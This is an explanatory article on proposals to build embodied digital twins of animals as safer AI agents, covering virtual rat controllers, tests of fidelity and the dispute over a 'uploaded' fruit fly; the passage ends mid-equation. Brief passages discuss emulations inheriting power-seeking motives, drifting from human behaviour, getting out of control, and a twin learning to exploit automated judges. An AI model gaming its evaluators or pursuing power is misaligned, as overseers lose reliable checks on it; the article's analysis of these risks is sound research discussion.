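# Embodied Digital Twins of Animals as a Proposed Route to Safer AI Agents

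## The proposal and why its authors expect safer agents

An embodied digital twin is a computer model of an animal's or a person's brain and body. Researchers train the model on recordings of brain activity and behaviour, then run it in a simulated body in a simulated environment. Neuroscientists mostly want such models for experiments that would be slow, invasive or impossible on a living animal. Some people who work on AI safety hope that twins could also serve as AI agents that humans would understand and predict better than conventional ones.

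*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed version of this proposal. The Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropic funder of longevity and neuroscience research, released the roadmap in November 2024, and its fifteen authors revised it in April 2025. It covers several routes from neuroscience to safer AI, most of which aim at a single property, such as robustness to unusual inputs. The digital twin is more ambitious because it would copy a mind along with whatever makes that mind safe. The authors ultimately want to copy a human mind, but the examples available to them are worms, flies and rats, and much of the argument changes when the twin is of a rat rather than a person.

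### The basic concepts

To build a digital twin of a laboratory rat, a team could record from electrodes in its brain and film it from every side as it forages in a box.

The twin's body is a skeleton with joints and muscles inside a physics simulator, a program that computes in very short time steps how masses, joints and contacts respond to forces. MuJoCo is a popular choice. The simulated body collapses unless a controller moves it. The controller, which machine-learning researchers also call a policy, is an artificial neural network that takes in the state of the body, and a goal if there is one, and outputs movement commands.

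A team can train a controller by reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries different actions and a training program adjusts it to increase a numerical reward, such as one point for each food pellet it reaches. This reward doesn't depend on how the body gets to the pellet, so a virtual rat might well get there on its back. Imitation learning addresses this by training the controller to reproduce recorded behaviour. Work on virtual animals usually does this with reinforcement learning too, using a reward for matching the real animal's movements.

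A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Scientists have complete connectomes for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and for the fruit fly.

### What counts as a twin

Mineault and colleagues take their definition from a footnote in an older roadmap, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg wrote in 2008. Let x(t) be the state of the brain and body at time t. A simulation starts from the state at some moment, x(T₀), and produces a predicted state x̂(t) for each later moment. It succeeds if the prediction never strays further than some tolerance ε from the truth:

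|x̂(t) − x(t)| < ε for all t > T₀.

The modeler chooses what goes into x. For the rat, it could include the voltage or firing rate of each neuron, the levels of chemicals that modulate the neurons, the position and speed of each limb, and the load on each muscle. It could also include the rat's connectome, since the wiring between neurons stores what the animal has learned.

Nobody can measure all of that in one rat at one instant, so the authors allow a variant in which the model receives a stretch of past recordings instead. They cite Takens' theorem, a result about dynamical systems. Roughly, under suitable conditions, a long enough series of measurements of a few quantities determines the system's full state, including the parts nobody measured. Ten seconds of partial recording may therefore contain information about the rat that a single partial snapshot lacks. However, the theorem assumes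 clean measurements of a deterministic system, and neural recordings are noisy.

Even so, a fixed ε for all future time is a very demanding standard. The authors expect small errors to grow, as they do in weather forecasts, so they also consider looser tests, such as whether an observer can tell the virtual animal from a real one.

The definition concerns only prediction. A rat twin that met it perfectly would bite whenever the rat would have, so any safety has to come from the animal the team copied.

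### Learning from the top down

Whole brain emulation is the older, bottom-up route to a simulated brain. Scientists map the brain's wiring, measure the electrical and chemical properties of its neurons, and simulate the whole system in the hope that behaviour emerges. Computers have already run networks of simplified neurons at the scale of the human brain, so Mineault and colleagues see data as the main bottleneck. They estimate that imaging one human brain within a decade would take about 50,000 electron microscopes, each running at the fastest published rate.

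To build a twin from the top down, the team records what the neurons and the body do and trains a generic network to reproduce it. The network's parts need not correspond to particular cells. Participants at a workshop in Berkeley in May 2024 called this the "lo-fi" approach and bottom-up emulation "hi-fi". Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, recorded their estimates for the lo-fi version: upwards of $20 million and four years for a mouse, $100 million and five to six years for a macaque, and $1–2 billion and seven years for a human. These figures are guesses, and the working group on lo-fi emulation put a comprehensive human model up to 20 years away. The hi-fi group considered its own approach safer, and the workshop's comparison table lists robustness out of distribution (in situations unlike the training data) among the lo-fi risks.

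A workshop held the year before prompted the interest in digital twins. Mineault and colleagues report that its participants judged emulation to be possibly the most valuable contribution neuroscience could make to AI safety, but also the least feasible. A learned twin is an attempt to keep some of that value in a more feasible form.

### Building the rat

The construction has four parts, and the rat shows what each of them contributes.

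The team begins with the senses. If another laboratory has already built a sensory digital twin of the rat's visual system, the team can reuse it. Such a twin predicts how neurons respond to an image, but it has no body and takes no actions. The team places a virtual camera where the rat's eyes would be and feeds its images to the twin. Vision is easier to model than touch or smell. Rats rely heavily on their whiskers, but nobody can yet measure the forces at the base of a whisker well while the animal runs free. Smell is also hard to simulate.

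The team then trains the base model, a network, to predict the next moment in the recordings of the rat's neurons and movements, correcting it when it is wrong. Language models learn to predict the next word in a text the same way. Electrodes reach only a small part of a rat's brain, so the team would have to combine partial recordings, probably from many rats, in which case the result would be a twin of rats in general more than of this one.

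A model of this sort can continue a recording, but it cannot interact with an environment. When a rat turns its head, it sees something new, which changes what its brain does next. No recording contains what the virtual rat would have seen if it had turned the other way. So the team puts the model into the simulated body. Software tracks the real rat's joints in the video, and the team trains the controller until the virtual joints follow the same paths. Groups have already done this much with rats and compared the trained network's activity with that of real brains.

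The last step is fine-tuning in the simulator. Recordings of a rat in a box don't show it crossing ice or climbing a ladder, and the simulator differs from the real box in many small ways. The team therefore trains the twin further on situations missing from the data, using imitation when there are examples to imitate and reinforcement learning otherwise. Mineault and colleagues compare this with how companies turn a raw language model into a chatbot.

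That comparison is apt, but it also exposes a weakness. A twin that learns to climb a ladder by trial and error is following a reward that engineers wrote, so it may climb in a way that no rat ever has. As this training continues, the twin becomes more capable, but its likeness to the animal becomes slightly more doubtful.

### The case for safety

The safety argument is older than the proposal. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave three reasons to think that emulating human brains would be a safer path to general AI than the alternatives. Mineault and colleagues restate these reasons and find a flaw in each.

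One reason to expect safer agents is mutual understanding. People have practiced predicting each other all their lives, and they could use that skill on an emulated person, who could also predict them. But an emulation might run so much faster than a human that it thinks for a week between two sentences of a conversation, and the skill may not carry over to such a mind.

Another problem is that an emulation of a person should inherit roughly that person's motives, and human motives include aggression and the pursuit of power. Citing history, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argued that very unequal societies have seldom treated their weaker members well, and that enhanced emulations living beside ordinary people would create a very unequal society.

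Bostrom's remaining reason is that he expects a slower takeoff. Brute-force emulation needs enormous investment in scanning equipment, so outsiders should be able to see it coming and prepare. However, a coarse simulation might speed up work on the next one.

The authors reply to all three flaws that simulations need only be *relatively* safer than other routes to general AI. This is a fair standard, but it makes the case depend on what the other routes look like, and on how much of Bostrom's reasoning about detailed human emulations also applies to learned twins. The argument from slower takeoff applies poorly, because it relied on emulation being expensive, and a learned twin is attractive because it costs less and uses ordinary machine-learning tools. The other two arguments depend on how faithful the copy is. A twin of a rat would not inherit human values at all, and mutual understanding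 would be limited to what people know about rats.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post, disputes even the relative claim, arguing that researchers can see far more of the internal states of language models than of an emulation, and will have put far more effort into designing and testing language models. The point about visibility does not really apply to learned twins, because a twin is an artificial network and anyone who runs it can read every activation. Rao reports that Mineault listed fully observable states among the main attractions of virtual brains at the Berkeley workshop. The point about effort does apply, since companies test their language models on a scale that no animal model has come near.

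The same writer worries about how emulations would behave over long periods, a concern that applies even more strongly to twins. Small errors in the brain's learning rules might leave an emulation coherent but altered, much as long-term drug use alters a person. Compressing an emulation into a network that needs less compute might preserve its behaviour over the next few seconds but not over months. A twin trained on short recordings would lack that long-term behaviour from the start.

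### What language models prove

Mineault and colleagues point to large language models as a reason to expect that imitation could produce something like a mind. These models are first trained to imitate human text, and after fine-tuning they show abilities that nobody programmed into them. The authors ask whether copying neural activity, bodies and behaviour together, rather than only the written traces of behaviour, might effectively simulate both human abilities and human safety properties.

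The precedent supports the claim about abilities. On safety, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same example. Language models show that a fairly accurate imitation of people is much easier to get than a system that works like a person inside, and so generalises as a person would in new situations. The post mainly argues that whole brain emulation research would speed up dangerous AI, but one of its other arguments applies directly to learned twins. Where researchers do not know how some part of the brain works, they can train a network to fill the gap. Training signals for usefulness are plentiful but those for being human are scarce, so the filled-in parts will tend to be competent and alien. The more of the model comes from such training, the less of the human brain's built-in alignment remains. The post imagines an emulation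 that passes for a person over 30 seconds, then drifts away from human behaviour as learning rules that no human has change it.

By that reasoning, a twin is almost entirely gap. Its defenders can answer that brain recordings are also a training signal for likeness, and a much richer one than text. The proposal depends on whether that signal is enough.

### Four constraints

Mineault and colleagues put the question in terms of a space of possible agents. Of all the systems that could behave intelligently, only a small share would behave in ways compatible with human beings. Ordinary training picks out some intelligent system and does little to determine which. A twin has to satisfy further constraints, and the authors hope that these steer the choice towards the safe share. They name four such "differentiators" from conventional AI:

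- Brain data may constrain a model more than behaviour alone. Many networks could produce the rat's movements, and fewer could produce its movements and its neural activity as well.
- A body and the ability to act may constrain it more than text or images do, since an embodied agent has to live with the consequences of its own movements.
- Connectomes may help, and so may what Anthony Zador, one of the authors, calls the genomic bottleneck: a genome is too small to list every connection in a brain, so evolution has had to find compact rules for wiring one.
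- Causal models may stay valid over a wider range of situations. To build one, experimenters stimulate neurons and measure what follows, as some have begun to do in *C. elegans*, instead of only recording what happens to occur together.

The authors describe connectomes and causal models as optional. They say that the usefulness of twins for AI safety rests on assumptions that are hard to evaluate, and that the central premise still needs careful examination. They cite studies in which extra constraints, such as consistency with a connectome, made models generalise more robustly, but they know of no precise mathematical theory of when a simulation stays stable.

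Robust generalisation is one thing and safety another, and a little probability keeps them apart. Pick an agent at random from all the intelligent ones. Learning that it satisfies a constraint C raises the probability that it is safe only under a certain condition:

P(safe | C) > P(safe) exactly when P(C | safe) > P(C).

The constraint helps only if safe agents satisfy it more often than intelligent agents in general do. Shrinking the set of candidates is not enough, since a constraint can exclude safe and unsafe agents in equal proportion, or exclude mostly safe ones.

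Constraining an agent to behave like an animal makes it safer only in the respects in which the animal is itself safe. Rats, for example, are good at keeping their footing, so a controller constrained to move a robot as a rat moves would plausibly help the robot stay upright on a wet floor and avoid falling onto people. The constraint does not help at all if "safe" means leaving other people's food alone.

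### Are humans safe?

The authors anticipate this objection in a box headed "Are Humans Safe?". They concede that people wage war, favour their own kind and fall for manipulation. Copying an exemplary person, such as Gandhi, would not settle the matter, they say. Even an accurate copy may turn out differently from its original in different circumstances, as identical twins do. They therefore propose reproducing only the properties worth having, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate.

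This reply is reasonable for neuroscience in general but fits the embodied twin poorly. Mineault and colleagues themselves say that selection is most straightforward when researchers copy the brain's goals or algorithms, because they can then isolate the desirable part and rebuild it. A twin that has to predict an animal's whole state to within ε copies everything the recordings contain, including aggression. To select afterwards, researchers would have to find the part of the trained network responsible for aggression and change it without damaging the rest. Mineault and colleagues think that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, might one day allow this kind of steering even in detailed brain models, but they call the prospect speculative.

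Another difficulty is that an animal's values may hardly show up in the data its twin learns from. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk, argues that researchers have barely explored the brain's training signals, the internal rewards and penalties that determine what an animal learns to do, and that evolution built many specific signals to suit each species' needs. A participant in the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* attributes innate human drives to a few thousand small, idiosyncratic groups of neurons, separate from the cortex's large and fairly uniform learning system, and notes that scientists characterise only about ten such groups a year. If that is right, recordings from a rat's motor areas would show how it walks to food but very little about why it wants the food. Imitation learning also leaves out the rat's own motives,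 because engineers supply the reward for matching its poses.

### What an animal could contribute

An animal twin could still offer a narrower benefit. Animals explore unfamiliar places without getting killed, recover when they slip, and cope with bodies that tire and get hurt. A controller with these habits would make a robot safer in the everyday sense, but it would not tell the robot what people want or make it care about that. It would also make the robot more capable. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the report of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025, covers much of the same ground without a safety argument. It describes brittle learning and the inability to deal with the physical world as gaps in what AI can do, and designing body and controller together as part of the remedy.

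An animal can also serve as a test of the premise. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) proposed something similar six years before the roadmap. Mineault and colleagues summarise its programme as simulating worms, fruit flies and zebrafish in biophysical detail, giving them realistic bodies in a simulated environment, and studying how intelligence and values emerge in them. These simulations would be built from the bottom up, which makes them emulations rather than learned twins. Both proposals rest on the idea that a body and an environment shape what an agent comes to value.

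In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a commenter who defends emulation makes a practical argument for starting small. The commenter says that an emulated mouse is very unlikely to get out of control however long it runs, and that people of ordinary intelligence can devise tests of whether it behaves like a mouse but can't do the same for the alignment of a superhuman AI. The commenter also claims, while admitting to having no evidence, that anyone who can faithfully emulate a chimpanzee can probably make a safe human emulation without understanding anything more. The step from animal to human looks even harder for learned twins, because testing whether a twin behaves like a mouse checks the fidelity of the copy, while the safety of a human twin would also depend on which human it copied and what the fine-tuning added.

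## Virtual rats trained on movement and compared with real brains

Research on virtual rats came from a collaboration between neuroscientists at Harvard and AI researchers at Google DeepMind. Mineault and colleagues list the group's work among their examples of what an embodied digital twin might look like. The group recorded from the brains of real rats, but used the recordings only for comparison, not to train the network. Its rats are therefore virtual animals, and they test the part of the proposal about bodies and behaviour.

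### A rat trained on rewards

Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues built the first version in MuJoCo from measurements of laboratory rats (*Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, 2019). The controller can move the body in 38 separate ways, called degrees of freedom. The network receives the joint angles, which way is up, contact at the paws, and a 64 × 64 pixel colour image from a camera on the head.

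The team trained one network by reinforcement learning on four tasks: running along a corridor with gaps to jump, collecting orbs in a maze, climbing out of a hilly bowl, and tapping an orb twice with a forepaw, 800 milliseconds apart with a tolerance of 100. The network had to infer its task from the image alone.

The researchers then studied the network with the methods they would use on a brain. The network has a core module, which learns to estimate future reward, and a policy module, which produces the movements. Activity in the core changed over 1 to 10 seconds and differed from task to task, while activity in the policy module changed within a fraction of a second and overlapped more between tasks that called for the same movements. When the team silenced 64 units in the last policy layer, the rat could no longer do the spinning jump it used to reach an orb. When they silenced units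 in the core, the rat could still do the jump but sometimes missed the orb.

These results modestly support the hope that people could understand such agents. The methods recovered a division of labour that the designers had built in, so they could check the answer, which neuroscientists can rarely do with a brain. But knowing which layer handles jumping is far from enough to predict what the virtual rat will do in a new place.

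The study used no recordings from rats, so Merel and colleagues could only note that some patterns, such as units firing in a fixed sequence during a practised movement, resembled earlier findings in animals. The virtual rat also did not move quite like a real one, because it was rewarded only for results.

### From film to forces

In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (2024), Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues instead rewarded the network for moving like a real rat. They filmed freely moving rats with six cameras and used software to locate 23 landmarks on the body in three dimensions, 50 times a second.

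The landmarks are on the surface of the animal, while the simulated skeleton bends at joints inside it. A fitting program therefore alternates between moving the skeleton until its markers lie as close as possible to the filmed landmarks and correcting its estimate of where each marker sits on the body. After several rounds, the team has an angle for every joint in every frame. For training, the team used 842 five-second clips, about 70 minutes of walking, rearing, grooming and similar behavior.

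Film shows where a limb went but not the forces that moved it. Those forces can be recovered with an inverse dynamics model, a function that calculates the forces needed to move the body from its current state to a desired next state. Harvard's *Want to make robots more agile?*, a news article about the study, gives the example of reaching for a cup of coffee, in which the brain works out the path the arm should follow and translates it into motor commands.

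A single paw moving in a straight line shows what the function has to do. Let the paw have mass m, position x and speed v, and suppose that it has to be at x* after a short time Δt. The constant force that gets it there is

F = 2m(x* − x − vΔt) / Δt².

A 2-gram paw moving at 10 centimetres per second coasts 2 millimetres in 20 milliseconds. If the film shows it moving 3 millimetres in that time, the controller must apply a force of 0.01 newtons to move it the extra millimetre. Calculating the forces for a whole rat is much harder, because moving one joint pulls on the others and the floor pushes back. The network learns which forces to apply by trial and error.

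The reward measures how closely the virtual rat follows the film. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MIMIC-MJX*, rebuilt the pipeline as open-source software, and in their version each term of the reward has the form

r = exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d is the mismatch in, say, the joint angles and σ is a tolerance that the researchers set. A perfect match earns 1, a mismatch of σ earns 0.61, and a mismatch of three times σ earns about 0.01. Other terms cover the position of the body, its orientation and the placement of the paws, and the program subtracts a cost for effort.

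### One control step

The 2024 controller has two parts, an encoder and a decoder, and acts every 20 milliseconds. The encoder receives the next few poses from the film, expressed as differences from the virtual rat's current pose. If the filmed rat is about to rear up on its hind legs, these differences include how far the virtual rat's head has to rise and its hips have to open. From them the encoder computes the averages and spreads of 60 distributions, and the program draws one random number from each. The 60 numbers are a compressed and slightly noisy code for what the body should do next.

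The decoder combines the code with the body's current state, including joint angles and velocities, and outputs 38 torques (turning forces), one for each controllable degree of freedom. MuJoCo applies the torques and moves the body, and the cycle repeats from its new state. If a paw slips, the next set of differences includes the slip, so the controller can correct it.

Zhang and colleagues call the code a "motor intention". The term overstates what the encoder does, because during imitation each movement, such as rearing, comes from film of a real rat and is not chosen by the encoder.

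### Comparing the network with the brain

The group had 607 hours of neural recordings from freely moving rats, some from the motor cortex and some from the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper region involved in producing learned movements. The virtual rat imitated the real rats' recorded movements, so the researchers had the activity of both real neurons and artificial units at each moment of the same movement.

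The researchers first tried to predict the firing of individual neurons in real rats. Their statistical models used either features of the rat's movement, such as joint angles and speeds, or the activity of the virtual rat's network. In both brain regions, the network's activity predicted firing better than any feature of the movement did.

The researchers also tested networks that learned other functions from the same kind of data, because a large network might predict brain activity better than a list of joint angles simply by describing movement in more detail. A forward model does the reverse of inverse dynamics, predicting the body's next state from its present state and the motor command. A forecasting model predicts upcoming movement from past movement. Both matched the brain less well than the inverse dynamics controller, which suggests that the problem the controller solves matters,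 and not just the size of the network.

For the second comparison, the researchers measured how much the activity of a whole population of neurons differed between each pair of behaviours, such as walking and grooming, which gave them a table of distances. They made the same kind of table for the network and compared the two, without having to match individual neurons to units. Again, the inverse dynamics network resembled the brain more closely than the alternatives.

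Aldarondo and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with both regions implementing inverse dynamics. The evidence is correlational, and neurons that only receive a copy of the motor command could show much the same pattern.

Inverse dynamics also depends on the body, since a torque that lifts a light head will not lift a heavy one. The study therefore included controls in which the network drove a rat with an altered body. When Zhang and colleagues changed the mass of their virtual rat's head, during or after training, its tracking error stayed close to normal. A controller can evidently compensate for a wrong body, so movement alone is a poor check on whether the simulated body is right.

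### The correction

In August 2025, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues published a correction to the paper. The program that extracts individual neurons' spikes from the raw recordings had a bug in its last step. At regular intervals, it deleted some neurons' spikes for short periods. The gaps made these neurons look badly recorded, so the quality filters removed them. The corrected data contain 2,654 probable single neurons in the striatum, up from 1,249, and 1,177 in the motor cortex, up from 843. The analysis that predicts individual neurons' activity now covers 1,788 of those in the striatum and 1,095 of those in the motor cortex.

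The researchers repeated their analyses on the larger set and report that all the results held, with effects of similar size. The bug had mostly excluded good neurons rather than added bad ones, so the correction is somewhat like a replication on extra neurons from the same animals.

### Useful noise

The random draw in the encoder turned out to matter. Training penalises the encoder when its code departs from plain random noise, so making the code more precise increases the penalty. In the open-source version, narrowing the spread of one of the code's numbers from 1 to 0.1 adds about 1.8 to the penalty before weighting. The network therefore performs best when it is precise only where imprecision would spoil the movement.

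That fits the minimal intervention principle from optimal control theory, which says that a good controller corrects only the errors that affect the task. A person lifting a cup has to keep it level, but the elbow can take a slightly different path each time. Correcting that variation would waste effort and add noise.

Aldarondo and colleagues found that the variability of the network's code differed between behaviours, and that these differences predicted how variable the real neurons were. To see what this pattern was for, they made the variability uniform in one condition and inverted it in another, so that the code was noisy where it had been precise. The virtual rat was more robust with the pattern it had learned than with either altered one.

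This pattern is the study's closest match to a property that a twin should have under the roadmap. Nobody programmed it in, and it helped the virtual rat cope with noise. However, the noise was inside the controller, and coping meant continuing to follow the recorded movements. That is different from being robust in an unfamiliar situation, where there is no recording to follow.

### Longer runs and other animals

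MIMIC-MJX made this kind of controller much easier to build. It runs thousands of simulated bodies in parallel on one graphics processor, and Zhang and colleagues applied it to a rat, a fruit fly, a stick insect, a worm and the foreleg of a mouse. The mouse leg and the worm have muscles, while motors at the joints drive the others. For the rat, most of the improvement on unseen clips came from the first 50 or so training clips, about four minutes of film, which is very little data by the standards of machine learning.

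The median distance was about 5 millimetres between the filmed landmarks and the fitted skeleton, and about 7 millimetres between the fitted skeleton and the virtual rat. Zhang and colleagues ran the controller on 22 three-hour recordings from seven rats, and stopped an episode whenever the virtual body strayed too far from the real one. About 83% of episodes were still running after two minutes, although the controller had trained on five-second clips.

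This is a big improvement on earlier systems, but a twin's error must, by definition, stay bounded for all future time. If episodes kept failing at the same rate, fewer than 1 in 200 would last an hour. The test is also far easier than the one in the definition, because the controller continually receives the real rat's upcoming poses, which a twin would have to predict.

### Giving the rat something to do

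The division into encoder and decoder lets researchers reuse what the virtual rat has learned. Zhang and colleagues froze the decoder, removed the encoder, and used rewards to train a new network to send codes to the decoder. These codes determine what the virtual rat does, and the decoder turns them into rat-like movements.

They compared reusing the decoder with training a network from scratch. On the bowl task, the reused decoder succeeded and the network trained from scratch failed. With simpler motors, the network trained from scratch succeeded but still moved unnaturally. On a task of running at a set speed, it reached 2 metres per second with a jittery gait unlike any real rat's. The reused decoder produced footfalls much like a real rat's but reached only about 0.6 metres per second, near the upper end of the speeds in its training film.

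This result illustrates, on a small scale, the roadmap's idea of steering the space of solutions. Imitating an animal ruled out a large class of strange solutions, but it also ruled out running fast. Zhang and colleagues could adjust this trade-off by adding noise to the decoder's information about its own body during training. With more noise, the rat later ran faster but less naturally. If safety depended on likeness to the animal, developers would have a standing incentive to give up some of that likeness for better performance.

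*A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026), from a team at Google, Mila, Harvard and other institutions, loosens the restriction. Its system, SCAMPER, learns from an hour of film what a rat in a given posture tends to do next. It uses two such models. One mostly continues the current movement, and a task network steers it by adding corrections. The other captures switches between behaviours, such as from walking to rearing, and the task network can hand control to it when the rat needs to explore. In a foraging task with treats far from the starting point, only the full system found them reliably.

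SCAMPER also walked, trotted and galloped at the requested speeds, although the training film contained no trotting or galloping. The researchers compared 18 features of each gait with measurements from real rats. The table gives the average difference from the real rats in standard deviations, so lower numbers mean a closer match.

| Controller | Walk | Trot | Gallop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCAMPER | 0.59 | 1.19 | 1.91 |
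| MIMIC-MJX, reused decoder | 1.28 | 2.72 | 2.74 |
| Trained from scratch | 3.44 | 11.01 | 5.91 |

Imitation helps even outside the situations in the film, which is encouraging for the proposal. But SCAMPER's difference from a real rat grows steadily as the situations become less like those filmed, from about half a standard deviation to nearly two. This is an expected weakness of fine-tuning by reward, and these figures measure it, at least for gait.

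### Embodiment without brain data

Of the roadmap's four differentiators, the 2024 study is most relevant to embodiment. The network learned to reproduce movements with a virtual body, and its activity came to resemble that of two brain regions it had no data from. Apparently the physics of moving a rat's body limits the workable solutions enough that evolution and reinforcement learning arrive at related ones.

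That result makes the value of brain data harder to judge. If a network trained only on movement can already predict most of the activity in the motor cortex, recordings from that region may add little as a training signal. Alternatively, the activity it fails to predict may reflect things that movement doesn't reveal, such as the rat's reasons for moving. To find out, someone would have to train otherwise identical controllers with and without neural activity and compare them in new situations.

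The 2024 controller follows a trajectory and does not choose goals. Harvard mentioned autonomy as a possible next step, and later systems have added it, but their goals come from rewards that engineers wrote. A task network could use the same natural gait for very different goals, such as reaching a treat or trampling it. The rats also have no muscles, and SCAMPER's cannot see or hear and has only a crude sense of smell. In *The embodied brain*, Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026) reserve the term "neuromechanical digital twin" for a model of one particular animal that researchers update continuously with measurements from it, and none of these rats comes close to meeting that definition.

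None of the studies measured safety. They report tracking error, reward, naturalness of gait and resemblance to neural activity. A simple first test could place a rat-like controller and one trained from scratch in an unfamiliar, cluttered room and count their falls and collisions. The simulators would need some work first. To save computing time, MIMIC-MJX simulates contact only between the ground and the rat's paws and skull.

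## Whether lifelike movement shows a faithful brain model

A virtual rat could move exactly like a real one and still have a controller that works nothing like a brain. This matters for safety because people would count on the copied brain to keep the agent predictable in places where nobody has filmed the animal. Researchers therefore need a way to tell whether a twin is faithful.

### Weather, climate and a judge

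Mineault and colleagues begin with short-term prediction, which their definition of a twin uses as its test. They define the prediction error as the typical difference between the twin and the animal in limb positions, joint angles or neural activity.

Over longer periods this test fails even good models. In a chaotic system, an error that starts at e₀ grows to roughly e₀·exp(λt) after time t, where λ is the rate of growth. The prediction stays within a tolerance ε only until about

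T = (1/λ) · ln(ε / e₀).

If errors in a fly's predicted posture start at a thousandth of what is tolerable and double every half second, the prediction is useless after five seconds. Measuring the starting posture ten times more accurately extends that by less than two seconds.

For long runs, Mineault and colleagues turn to the difference between weather and climate. A forecaster can't say whether it will rain on a given day next April, but can say how much rain usually falls in April. A twin should likewise get the long-run statistics of behaviour and neural activity right. One measure they mention is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how often the real animal is in each state i, P(i), with how often the twin is, Q(i):

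D = Σ P(i) · ln(P(i) / Q(i)).

If a fly spends 60% of its time walking, 30% grooming and 10% resting, a twin with the same percentages scores 0. A twin that walks 80% of the time and grooms 10% scores about 0.16. However, a twin with the right percentages scores 0 even if it grooms at random and real flies groom only when dusty, unless the researchers count dustiness as part of the state.

Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed an embodied Turing test, in which a human judge tries to tell a virtual animal from the real one. A virtual beaver only has to behave as beavers generally do, not reproduce what a particular beaver did. The judge should see it in many environments, including some it was not trained in. Automated judges would make the test cheaper, but a twin trained to satisfy one might learn to exploit its mistakes.

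Researchers can apply the first two tests to neural activity as well as movement. The judge sees only behaviour, and a 2026 dispute over fruit flies clearly showed the weakness of that kind of evidence.

### Wiring and bodies for a fly

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) note in *The digital sphinx* that the fly is the only animal with legs whose brain and nerve cord scientists have mapped almost completely. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In September 2026, Google and the Janelia research campus published a map of a male's whole central nervous system, including the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to the spinal cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map so far.

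A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of the neurons (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Anyone who simulates a connectome has to guess, measure or fit the missing values.

There are also two detailed physics models of the whole fly body, and both can walk without a connectome. Researchers at Janelia published one in *Nature* in 2025. It has an accurate outer skeleton and a network that learned to imitate the walking and flight of real flies. According to Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*, the model can also steer its flight by sight. The other, NeuroMechFly v2 from the Swiss university EPFL, has 87 joints and, according to EPFL's *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate*, virtual eyes and antennae.

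### The "uploaded" fly

Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, connected a brain model to one of these bodies. In March, its chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the result was a real uploaded animal with "91% behavior accuracy". He also argued that an uploaded person would be aligned because the upload would keep that person's values, which is close to the roadmap's hope for a human twin.

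The brain model came from a study that Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and colleagues published in 2024. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

w = c · s · n,

where n is the number of synapses from j to i, s is +1 if j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, and c is one constant for the entire brain, which Shiu and colleagues set by trial and error. Even this crude model reproduced parts of the circuits for feeding and grooming.

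Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the company connected this brain to NeuroMechFly. When the virtual fly touches sugar, the software activates the brain model's taste neurons and runs the brain for 15 milliseconds. It then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. For example, two types control steering and another controls forward speed. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn these commands into leg movements. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, and the cycle repeats.

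A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and Eon used only a handful. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affected variables such as turning speed. The company calls the activity in the simulated fly's visual system somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affected behaviour. It also warns against treating the demonstration as proof that wiring alone can produce everything a fly does. This account is much more careful than the announcement two days earlier.

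Neuroscientists objected mostly to the announcement. In The Verge's report, *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), Alexander Bates of Harvard Medical School said that Eon should have used clearly defined measures to compare the behaviour with real data. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said that Eon was not even close to capturing the whole brain. The 91% accuracy figure can't be interpreted without a list of behaviours and a rule for what counts as a match, and Eon's technical account gives neither.

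The walking controllers are a more basic problem. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body model that can already balance and walk hides the brain model's errors, and that even a random signal could produce fly-like behaviour. A short script that made the virtual fly groom when dusty, eat when touching sugar and otherwise walk towards food might have produced much the same video. Shiu conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the virtual fly was not a full copy of a fly, and suggested calling it a digital twin. It would not be an embodied digital twin in the roadmap's sense either, since nobody trained the brain model on recordings of a fly's neural activity.

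### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton's group at the University of Washington posted a preprint about a "digital sphinx", a virtual animal that deliberately pairs the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans* with the mismatched body of a fly.

The researchers simulated the worm's 302 neurons, setting connection strengths based on synapse counts and on whether each neuron excites or inhibits. The fly's body has 148 sensor readings for the angles of its legs and body and how fast those angles are changing. The researchers fed random mixtures of these readings to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally responds to touch, chemicals or something else. A trainable network then compressed the activity of the worm's motor neurons into a code of 16 numbers and decoded it into torques for the 42 actuators in the fly's legs. The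 researchers trained this network by reinforcement learning to imitate film of real flies, using the same MIMIC-MJX software as for the virtual rat.

The sphinx walked very much like a fly, with realistic joint angles and leg coordination. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in its whole body. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the model is biologically meaningless and offers no insight into either animal.

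It works because all the learning happens in the decoder. In outline, each step is

h(t+1) = f(W·h(t) + R·s(t)), u(t) = D(m(t)),

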